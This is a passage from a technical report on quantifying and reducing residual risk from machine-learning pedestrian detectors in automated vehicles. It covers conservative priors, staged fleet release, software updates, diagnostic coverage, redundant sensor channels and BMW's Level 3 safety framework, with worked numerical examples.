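The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity of interest. For the expected failure rate, the unfavourable part of the prior lies at a point that moves as the test grows longer, whereas for confidence in a bound it stays just above the bound. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior for the other calculation gives results that are too optimistic. An engineer who reuses a "conservative" prior from a different analysis may therefore lose the guarantee that the result is conservative.

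### After a failure

A single failure sharply increases the failure-free operation needed to support a claim. Suppose a fleet has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for its makers to claim that it matches human drivers, and then has a fatal crash. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the fleet must drive about 1.5 billion more miles without another death before its makers can repeat the claim with the same confidence.

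The reason is a second limit in the prior. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have fewer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or engine can always fail. After a death, the worst prior puts the good cars at this limit instead of at the target. A death is almost impossible at this limit, so it looks like strong evidence that the car is bad. The result is therefore sensitive to the limit, which few people could estimate well. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 3.9 billion miles are needed after one death. Raising the limit a thousandfold, to one death in 10¹² miles, would reduce this to about 2.2 billion.

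Records that omit the type of failure create another difficulty. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned path, and can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. If it has made no errors, the distinction doesn't matter. After one error, an assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can regain confidence after enough further successes. If the log shows that the error was a needless intervention, an assessor with the same beliefs may never regain it, because those beliefs leave open the possibility that a good monitor almost never intervenes needlessly.

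This requirement is infinite because the prior is extreme, and it becomes finite once the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. But Salako and Muhammad are still right that an assessor who applies a conservative method to a coarse log can reach an overoptimistic conclusion. Their analysis also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so wrong labels need separate treatment.

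### Releasing in stages

Before a company puts ten cars on the road, it can ask whether they are likely to get through the next few months without a mishap. It may not need to prove a lifetime failure rate first. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this into a rule for expanding a fleet by "bootstrapping", which means using safe operation on a small scale to gain confidence for operation on a larger one.

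The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the required confidence holds. In the simplest case, the assessor has some prior confidence that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. The horizon then depends only on that confidence and the amount of mishap-free operation so far. The table gives the prior confidence needed for several horizons.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
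|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

After 1,000 trips without a mishap, an assessor with 82 per cent prior confidence can be 95 per cent confident that the next 1,000 will also be free of mishaps. If the claim covers a hundred times as many trips as the past record, almost all of the final confidence has to come from the prior.

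A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than a fleet of constant size. Suppose the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate from the start, so total operation grows with the square of time. If the horizon is five times past operation, the fleet reaches it when total operation is six times the past amount, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as the past period. One mishap-free year therefore supports a claim about the next 1.45 years, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

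Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that operate at a closed site for two years, after which the manufacturer adds ten a month. The horizon falls to 10 months when this expansion begins. If the manufacturer adds only three a month during the first year of production, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Regulators could use such a calculation to limit how fast a fleet grows.

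Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence in perfection for cars on public roads, so they use a small accident rate as an approximate substitute. This works only while the fleet has driven so little that such a rate would add almost no chance of an accident. In their example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. If the required confidence of no accident is 90 per cent, one car that drives safely for a month justifies operating three cars the next month. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation holds for about 100 car-months. After that, the developers need further evidence for a lower rate, for instance from simulation or formal verification.

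The method also requires early trips to resemble later ones, but a single test car cannot visit all the regions where a fleet will operate. In the version that assumes perfection is possible, any mishap reduces confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be a strong warning, but unsuitable for a large fleet, where even acceptable cars will eventually have accidents.

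### Who bears the risk early on

Before the first trip there is no past operation, so the confidence horizon is zero. The first stage depends entirely on the prior, and if the prior is wrong, people around the car may be harmed before the error is discovered. Passengers may have agreed to take part in a trial, but pedestrians and other drivers usually have not. The company and its later customers receive much of the benefit of what is learned from the trial.

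Confidence in a system before operation has proved badly misplaced in other industries. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In the later *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which thorough assessment beforehand still went wrong.

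The accepted risk also accumulates over the stages. In the example with 80 per cent prior confidence, each stage may carry up to a 10 per cent chance of a mishap. The total chance over all stages can approach 20 per cent, which is all of the initial doubt. A regulator who approves one stage at a time should therefore also know the total.

A human safety driver reduces the danger to others but makes the record harder to interpret. Developers often count disengagements, the times when the human takes over from the automated system. Zhao and colleagues do not accept a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety. A driver may take over needlessly out of nervousness, or may be inattentive and miss a dangerous situation that ends well by luck. As the car improves, the driver may trust it more and react less readily, which reduces the count further. Rewarding companies for a low count could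 also encourage drivers to leave the system engaged for too long.

### Indicators in service

Staged release works only if someone notices when the cars become less safe. Safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators, such as injuries and collisions, from leading indicators, such as near misses, which may reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Leading indicators provide more data, but engineers have to show how they relate to accidents.

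*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold and a stated amount of exposure. Its example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its distance from the runway's centre line as it taxis. One indicator allows at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. Others count failures of individual safeguards, such as the system not switching off a faulty perception function. The engineers link each indicator to the part of the safety case it supports, so that when one is breached they know which claim to re-examine and how the estimated risk has changed.

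These links help detect practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards without immediate harm. An airport might let aircraft stray further from the centre line in good weather to speed up traffic. Months without an accident can then hide the reduced safety margin. For a pedestrian detector, engineers could track late detections, disagreements between camera and radar, and the share of driving on rainy nights.

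A threshold on rare events is a weak test by itself. An aircraft system operating at the permitted rate has a 26 per cent chance of having more than one departure in a million operations, and a system with three times that rate has a 20 per cent chance of staying within the threshold. Dividing the limit among situations also needs care. For a situation that makes up a tenth of operations, Denney and Pai adapt the indicator by allowing one departure in 100,000 operations in that situation. If ten such situations each had this allowance, the total could reach ten times the original limit.

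Field monitoring also requires a judgement about what would have happened if the system had not acted. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can use the recorded speeds and distances to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The reconstruction depends on a model of how the other road users would have behaved. Salako and Muhammad also recommend recording the software version and driving conditions with every decision, which lets analysts separate old evidence from new.

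### Updates and new places

Test miles driven before a software update are evidence about the old version of the function. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test evidence for a reliability claim only if the tests used the software version the claim covers. Under a strict reading, a company that updates its cars every month would never accumulate enough evidence. Ignoring updates is worse, because a new release can introduce a fault, as happened in Waymo's school-bus case.

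Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles needed as evidence that it matches human drivers. If φ is 100 per cent, all of those miles count for the new version. If φ is 99 per cent, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and if φ is 80 per cent it needs about 170 million.

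The new version needs more than the original 69 million, even though the assessor believes it is probably better, because the 90 per cent confidence in the engineering target applied to the old version and carries over to the new one only through φ. If the assessor has direct evidence that the new version meets the target, for example from repeating the verification, the calculation should include that too.

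Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles with the old version increase the number that the new version needs. They make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe and therefore, under the worst-case prior, that the new version is less safe than the old one.

The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to another city, where φ is the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car. Widening the ODD from daytime to night is harder to justify this way. The old record contains no night driving, and the detector may have weaknesses that appear only in the dark, so a high φ would need evidence from outside that record. The situation-specific estimates in *CUBICS* could show which part of the wider ODD has no data, though they too would need correction after an update.

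A downward trend in failures over many updates cannot replace φ. Zhao and colleagues point out that reliability can improve on average even when some updates make it worse. A forecast from the trend would not reflect a bad update until the next failure, and by then the fleet may have driven millions of miles.

### What crash records can settle

A fleet's crash record measures harm directly, but rarer harms take more miles to measure. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles on public roads by 2020. Human drivers would cause an average of 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have an 80 per cent chance of recording no deaths. At 100 million miles, the chance would still be 34 per cent.

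Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes more driving than showing that it is no worse. Zhao and colleagues report a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that demonstrating a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Collisions at the earlier benchmark of one per 3.85 million kilometres are about 38 times as frequent as deaths, so showing a 20 per cent reduction in them would take about 130 million miles.

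A low rate of minor collisions does not fill the gap, because serious failures may have different causes, as with near misses. Cars may avoid scrapes in slow traffic because they keep their distance and do not rush, while a rare failure to recognise a person on a fast road could cause most of the deaths.

The human benchmark needs as much attention as the fleet's count. A national average includes motorways, country roads and every kind of driver, whereas a robotaxi fleet may work only in certain districts, at moderate speeds and in good weather. A fair comparison therefore uses human crashes on similar roads in similar conditions, and the same definition of a crash for both. A company's sensors may record every slight contact, but people often do not report a scratched bumper, so comparing the raw counts would make the fleet look worse than it is. Deaths are reported more completely, but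 dividing the human data by road, speed and weather leaves few deaths in each group.

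## Reducing the remaining risk at the level of the whole system

The methods described so far change what developers can claim about a detector, but the detector still misses just as many pedestrians. Developers can reduce the remaining risk by changing the system around it. If a radar detects the person the model missed, or the car is moving slowly enough to stop in time, the error does no harm.

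### Diagnostic coverage

The share of the model's hazardous errors that such a mitigation detects or neutralises is its diagnostic coverage (DC). A mitigation may catch nearly all errors of one kind and none of another, so engineers calculate the remaining risk for each class of error and add up the results:

system failure probability = sum over all error classes of (probability of a hazardous error) × (1 − DC)

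This product follows from Burton's definition of coverage, though he does not write it out. In his version of the argument, developers must meet two targets for each class of error, one for the model's performance and one for coverage, before they infer that the system meets its acceptance criterion.

For the pedestrian detector, the conservative bound from 40,000 test encounters was about 14 misses in 10,000, and the tolerable risk was 2.5 in 10,000. The mitigation therefore needed coverage of 1 − 2.5/14, or about 82 per cent. Developers who relied on the measured rate of 2.0 in 10,000 would have seen no need for mitigation and released a detector with an achieved risk of 3.7 in 10,000. With true coverage of 82 per cent, the achieved risk would fall to about 0.7 in 10,000.

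An overall coverage figure can hide where the errors remain. For example, a monitor might catch 95 per cent of the misses by day and on dry nights, but none on rainy nights.

| Condition | Achieved risk without monitor, per 10,000 | With monitor | Conservative bound without monitor, per 10,000 | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.8 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Dry night | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 0.18 |
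| Rainy night | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| All conditions | 3.7 | 2.1 | 13.7 | 7.9 |

The car would now be safe enough, but its developers could not show that it was. Catching the last 5 per cent by day and on dry nights would lower the bound by only 0.3, so they have to do something about rainy nights.

Burton expects missed objects to be harder to catch than false detections, because other software can check a pedestrian the model reports but has no report to check when the model misses one. He warns that some misses may have no effective countermeasure during operation. He therefore suggests tuning the model to miss fewer people, accepting more false detections, and filtering those out afterwards.

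### Checking and correcting the model's output

Plausibility checks use knowledge of how the world behaves. A person running at 5 metres per second moves about 17 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second, so a detection that jumps ten metres from one frame to the next is probably wrong. If a pedestrian disappears from two frames and then reappears nearby, the software can assume that the person was there in those frames too. These checks work for scattered errors, but they don't help when the model never detects a person, and Burton notes that consecutive errors are harder to catch.

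Other software corrects detections that are roughly right. A detector marks each pedestrian with a rectangular box, and a path planner that treats everything outside the box as free space could steer into a leg that sticks out. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) show in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that the usual quality score, intersection over union (IoU), does not account for this danger. IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. A box that leaves out part of the person can score above 0.5, while a safer, oversized box that contains the whole person can score below 0.5.

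The paper proposes enlarging every box. Developers measure how much each box in the training data would have to grow to contain the labelled pedestrian, then apply the largest increases to all boxes in operation. In the paper's example, every box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

Cheng and colleagues then used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to test whether enlarging the boxes makes them cover every pedestrian in the ODD. They assumed that the enlargement is sufficient on the training data and that the training data faithfully represent the ODD. The proof failed until they also assumed that every label contains the whole pedestrian and added a simple rule about boxes inside boxes. An engineer who had combined full confidence in the two original premises would have been fully confident in a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues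 acknowledge that the premise about representativeness is also far stronger than any developer could justify, because it requires the model to behave everywhere in the ODD as it did on the training images.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculate the enlargement without relying on training data. They assume that every detection has an IoU of at least α. In the worst case, the predicted box has the right height and touches one side of the true box, but covers only the share α of its width. Software enlarges a box from its centre, so half its width has to grow from α/2 to α/2 + (1 − α), measured in widths of the true box. The required factor is therefore

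(2 − α) / α

For α = 0.5, the box has to become three times as wide and three times as high. On a small set of images from a driving simulator, the largest factor that any car needed in width was 2.26. The average was 1.08 and the standard deviation was 0.12, so the largest value lay about ten standard deviations above the average. Even a factor set six standard deviations above the average, 1.78, would have left part of at least one car uncovered.

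Enlarged boxes make the car brake for and steer around empty space. Schuster and colleagues therefore subtract any buffer the planner already adds. With a buffer of 50 centimetres on each side, the enlargement factor for cars falls only from 3 to 2.87, because the calculation has to allow for a seven-metre car standing diagonally across the view. If every detection had an IoU of at least 0.9, a buffer of 82 centimetres would be enough without any enlargement. Neither enlargement nor a buffer helps when the detector misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge.

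Object detectors usually propose many overlapping bounding boxes and discard all but the highest-scoring one in each group. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) points out that this step can remove the only box large enough to contain the object, and replaces the step with a procedure that always leaves such a box in place, provided that the model's errors stay within assumed limits.

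### Monitors for unfamiliar and uncertain inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the inputs resemble the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes one that works on batches of 50 images. Its developers added blur and artificial fog to test images to lower a network's accuracy. They measured how far the network's internal features had moved from those of the training data and fitted a curve relating this distance to the share of wrong answers. In operation, the curve converts the measured distance into a score, where 0 means that the batch resembles the training data.

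For a network that recognises traffic signs, ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers between 0.88 and 1.00. House numbers are an easy case because nobody would expect them from a traffic-sign camera. For a person detector, familiar images scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and street scenes from a different dataset between 0.43 and 0.47. Fraunhofer IESE did not count how many of the detector's errors the monitor would have caught, so the scores do not give a diagnostic coverage.

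Collecting a batch also takes time. At 30 frames a second, 50 images take 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres. The monitor might detect gathering fog, but the car could hit the man carrying a mattress before images of him made up much of a batch.

A monitor can instead use the model's confidence in each detection and slow the car when confidence is low. This approach depends on the confidence scores being accurate, and it cannot help when the model classifies a person as background with high confidence.

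Even an excellent monitor for unfamiliar inputs has limited coverage if most errors occur on familiar ones. Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this was often true on popular computer-vision benchmarks. In the worked example, a monitor that treated every rainy night as unfamiliar could cover at most 54 per cent of the misses. Vasiliuk also argues against judging the danger of unfamiliar inputs by the average, because the chance of meeting at least one grows with use. If one encounter in 10,000 involves something the model has never seen, a fleet has a 55 per cent chance of at least one such encounter in a year of 8,000 encounters.

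False alarms are another problem. Suppose a monitor flags 82 per cent of the encounters in which the detector misses someone and 1 per cent of the rest. In 10,000 encounters it would flag about three misses and raise 100 false alarms. If the car brakes hard each time, most of its emergency stops will be unnecessary. Raising the monitor's threshold would reduce the false alarms but also lower its coverage.

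### A second channel

A redundant channel does the same job as the model separately, for instance by looking for pedestrians with radar. Its coverage depends on how often it fails when the model fails. If it misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians the camera-based detector misses, the achieved risk falls from 3.7 to 0.037 in 10,000.

But heavy rain could affect both channels. If the second channel misses half of the people whom the first one misses on rainy nights, the risk on those nights falls only from 2.0 to 1.0 in 10,000. The total is also about 1.0, which is 27 times as high as if the second channel missed 1 per cent of the first one's misses in all conditions. The detector would still meet its criterion, but its developers could not show this from the conservative bound, which would fall only to about 3.9. To bring the bound below 2.5, they would have to show that the second channel misses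 no more than 32 per cent of the first one's misses on rainy nights.

A common-cause failure affects several channels for the same reason. Developers try to prevent such failures by building the channels differently. However, in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that neural networks with the same visual task made correlated errors even when they had separate training data, architectures and training runs. The correlation persisted when the researchers used a training objective designed to make the networks independent. A plausible explanation is that some images are hard for any camera-based network. For example, a person in dark clothes on an unlit road is barely visible in the image.

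Gottschalk and colleagues tested networks that perform the same task with the same kind of sensor. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, do not need street lighting, so they should share fewer weaknesses with a camera. They have other weaknesses, though, and developers still need evidence of how often all the sensors fail together.

### BMW's Level 3 framework

BMW relied heavily on redundancy for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 of the usual scale of driving automation, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that supported the system's release and regulatory approval. Its examples use simplified numbers, not the production car's figures.

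The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance. BMW applies it at each of three levels of injury severity and adds a safety factor. Engineers list the hazardous scenarios and give each one a share of the permitted risk. They then have three options:

- They can accept the hazard. In one example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours, which is rare enough to need no special measure.
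- They can change the product. Automatic lane changes would have required a failure rate that seemed unrealistic with the planned sensors, so the engineers in the example drop the feature.
- They can require the system to handle the scenario safely, and set a maximum failure probability.

In the main example, the vehicle ahead steers around a stationary car that partly blocks the lane, and the automated car has to react. This happens once every 50 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause at most one fatal collision per billion hours, the permitted failure probability is 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1), or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

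Werling and colleagues estimate such probabilities as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which is the expected failure probability if all values were equally plausible before testing. Reaching 5 × 10⁻⁷ this way takes about 2 million trials without a failure, while the zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence would require 6 million. It is not feasible to run either number of trials on a test track.

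The engineers therefore divide the task among a camera, a lidar and a radar. Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking if one comes closer than a safe distance. The car brakes if at least two of the three request it, so a single channel can neither prevent necessary braking nor cause unnecessary braking. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the channels miss the obstacle, and the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two miss it is

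p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Suppose the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Their estimated failure probabilities are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, and the formula gives 1.1 in 100,000 for the vote. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 trials without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the vote reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. The reduction is larger for stricter targets. Reaching 5 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 2,450 encounters without a miss by any channel, roughly 800 times fewer than the 2 million trials needed in black-box testing.

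The result of 1.1 in 100,000 is still 22 times the permitted probability for the blocked lane. A later example in the paper gives the three channel probabilities at a tenth of their correct values, and a reader who used them in the formula would wrongly conclude that the vote met the target.

The whole saving depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters with a blocked lane, an unusual load on the stationary vehicle makes two channels miss it at once. The vote then fails at least that often, which is nine times the calculated probability and 200 times the permitted one. A test of 1,000 trials would have a 90 per cent chance of including no such case.

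Werling and colleagues assume independence only in the first analysis. They report that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background, and that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. They represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. For example, the car's speed and the obstacle's angle affect the detection distance of all three sensors. The network can include only common causes that engineers have identified. For complete failures of a channel, the engineers rely on different sensor principles and separate training data. Werling and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate how strongly these failures depend on each other because they are so rare.

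A simulation of 100,000 blocked lanes, drawn from this network, gave 1.12 collisions with severe or fatal injuries per million hours. Human drivers in the example cause 0.15 per million hours in all scenarios together. The engineers found that the main cause was the car's speed and that more precise control would have made little difference. They rejected faster reactions, which would have required removing a filter that prevents false braking, and a lower top speed, which would have made the system unavailable too often. In the data, cars usually blocked the lane because traffic in the next lane had stopped. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane, and chose the limit so that the estimated risk stayed within the budget.

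Redundancy did not allow BMW to relax the development process. ISO 26262 allows engineers to develop redundant parts to a lower grade only if each part could satisfy the safety requirement alone. None of the three perception channels can, so each keeps the original grade. Werling and colleagues explain how BMW reached its risk estimate and state that monitoring in service shows the system operating as expected. They publish no failure rates or mileage, so outsiders cannot compare the estimate with the achieved risk.

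### Lower speed

Driving more slowly makes many late detections harmless. Werling and colleagues calculate the distance a car needs to stop as v²/(2a) + v × T, plus a margin for control errors, where v is the speed, a the deceleration and T the reaction time. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, a car needs about 21 metres from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h, ignoring the margin. If the detector recognises a pedestrian only 12 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits the person at about 40 km/h, while a car travelling at 30 km/h stops about three metres before reaching them.

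Lower speed therefore has high coverage for late detections. It has none for people the detector misses entirely, although it makes their injuries less severe. Its benefit is also smaller in the rain. If the deceleration on a wet road is only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and still hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h.

### Leaving out the dangerous conditions

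Werling and colleagues consider changing the product definition, which includes the ODD, to be usually the most powerful way to reduce risk. For the pedestrian detector, the earlier figure of 1.7 in 10,000 without rainy nights holds only if the car recognises every rainy night. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, the risk is about 2.1 in 10,000. It has to recognise at least 62 per cent for the achieved risk to stay within 2.5 in 10,000. The conservative bound without rainy nights is still 6.2 in 10,000, so the developers would need 60 per cent coverage for the remaining conditions.

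A smaller ODD can also make the acceptance criterion stricter. If human drivers have fewer accidents on dry roads, a positive risk balance requires the car to be safer there too.

The car has to measure the limits to recognise them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) develops a method for a self-parking car. The method traces possible collisions back to conditions that sensors can measure, such as rainfall, visibility, light and speed. During operation, a Bayesian network combines these measurements with evidence about the data and the model to estimate how likely the object detector is to behave correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

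They also let an algorithm refine the limits of the ODD from simulated drives. The published rules show why engineers have to check the result. In certain light, one rule places every speed above 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another readmits speeds above 57 km/h if rainfall stays below a limit. The first rule is probably missing an upper speed limit. Even with that limit restored, the car could drive at 60 km/h but not at 50 km/h in the same conditions. This is more likely to reflect gaps in the simulated drives than a real difference in safety.

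### Hazards created by the fallback

When a monitor finds a problem, the car has to respond safely. It might slow down, ask the driver to take over or stop in its lane, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. Solmaz, Stettinger and Wottawa, in *Residual Risk Management Strategies at System Level presented for ACC/LKA Behavioural Competencies*, prefer a graded response. They injected faults to test layers of monitors for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and concluded that restricting only the affected part of the ODD or of the car's behaviour is a promising way to keep residual risk acceptable. Such tests show how the monitors handle the injected faults, which may differ from the errors a learned function makes on the road.

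Stopping the car carries its own risk, which is "minimal" only compared with continuing. In the worked example, misses cause about 1.5 serious injuries per 10 million hours, and a mitigation with 82 per cent coverage prevents about 1.2 of them. The same mitigation might also stop the car unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 might cause a serious injury, for instance because a lorry hits the stationary car. The unnecessary stops would then cause one serious injury per 10 million hours and cancel most of the benefit. A calculation that includes only the detector's misses would not show this loss.

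The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the function it replaces. Werling and colleagues describe a car that loses steering control on a slippery road, detects the failure and brakes, but cannot stop in time because the road is slippery. A person asked for help can also give a wrong answer, as the remote assistant did in Waymo's school-bus case.

BMW treats frequent minimal risk manoeuvres as a safety problem. In an example of its field monitoring, a team works around the clock to examine every such stop in the fleet, and the company switches the system off on stretches of road where stops cluster unexpectedly.

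### Estimating the coverage

The calculation with 82 per cent assumes that developers know the coverage, but they have to estimate it from the rare encounters in which the model fails. The detector missed 8 pedestrians in the 40,000 test encounters. Even if a radar caught all 8, the developers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that its coverage is at least 69 per cent. Coverage of 69 per cent would reduce the conservative bound of 14 in 10,000 to about 4.3 in 10,000, which is still too high. To support 82 per cent, the radar would have to catch 16 misses out of 16, and the developers would need about 85,000 encounters in the same mix to observe that many misses.

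Testing the camera and radar together does not avoid the difficulty. Even if the combination made no errors in the 40,000 encounters, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 6.9 in 10,000 after weighting for the ODD, because the test included only 200 encounters on rainy nights.

Coverage has its own assurance gap, for the same reasons as the failure rate. The monitor that catches 95 per cent of misses by day and on dry nights but none in the rain would have a coverage of about 70 per cent in the developers' test mix but 44 per cent in the ODD, because the test mix has too few rainy nights. The radar's coverage is also overestimated if annotators overlook the people whom both the camera and the radar miss. Herd and Burton found that single estimates of machine-learning metrics tend to overstate performance, so a lower bound is the safer choice for coverage too.

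Updating the model can change a monitor's coverage even if the monitor stays the same. If retraining removed all the detector's misses by day and on dry nights, the car would be safer, but the monitor's coverage would drop to zero because it catches none of the remaining misses, which all happen on rainy nights. Developers who calculated the remaining risk from the new failure rate and the old coverage would underestimate it.

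Combining measures requires similar care. Two monitors that each detect 80 per cent of errors together detect 96 per cent if their failures are independent, but only 80 per cent if they both detect the same errors.

### Conservatism and mitigation compared

A conservative claim protects pedestrians only if it leads developers to delay, restrict or improve the function. Mitigation changes what happens on the road, but may create new hazards.

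| | Conservative claim | System-level mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on achieved risk | None by itself | Lower by the true coverage, minus any harm from false alarms and fallbacks |
| Main cost | More tests, delay, and rejection of some functions that are safe enough | Extra sensors and computing, false braking, and times when the system is unavailable |
| Conditions that nobody listed | Covered only if an assumption allows for them | Covered if another channel or measure still works in them |
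| What can make it fail | Wrong assumptions about the evidence | Common causes and overestimated coverage |

The difference matters most for conditions that developers did not list. If an unforeseen reflection hides a pedestrian from the camera, a radar may still detect the person. An argument for mitigation can therefore succeed even where developers understand the environment poorly, provided they have good evidence that the channels fail for different reasons.

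Developers can also use test data to reduce the mitigation they need. Werling and colleagues recommend starting with cautious assumptions, finding which contribute most to the estimated risk, and replacing those with data. In the worked example, the 1,800 additional tests on rainy nights lower the required coverage from 82 to 73 per cent, and ten times the original data lower it to 57 per cent. More testing does not change the true requirement of 32 per cent, because the detector alone has an achieved risk of 3.7 in 10,000 and only 2.5 in 10,000 is tolerable.
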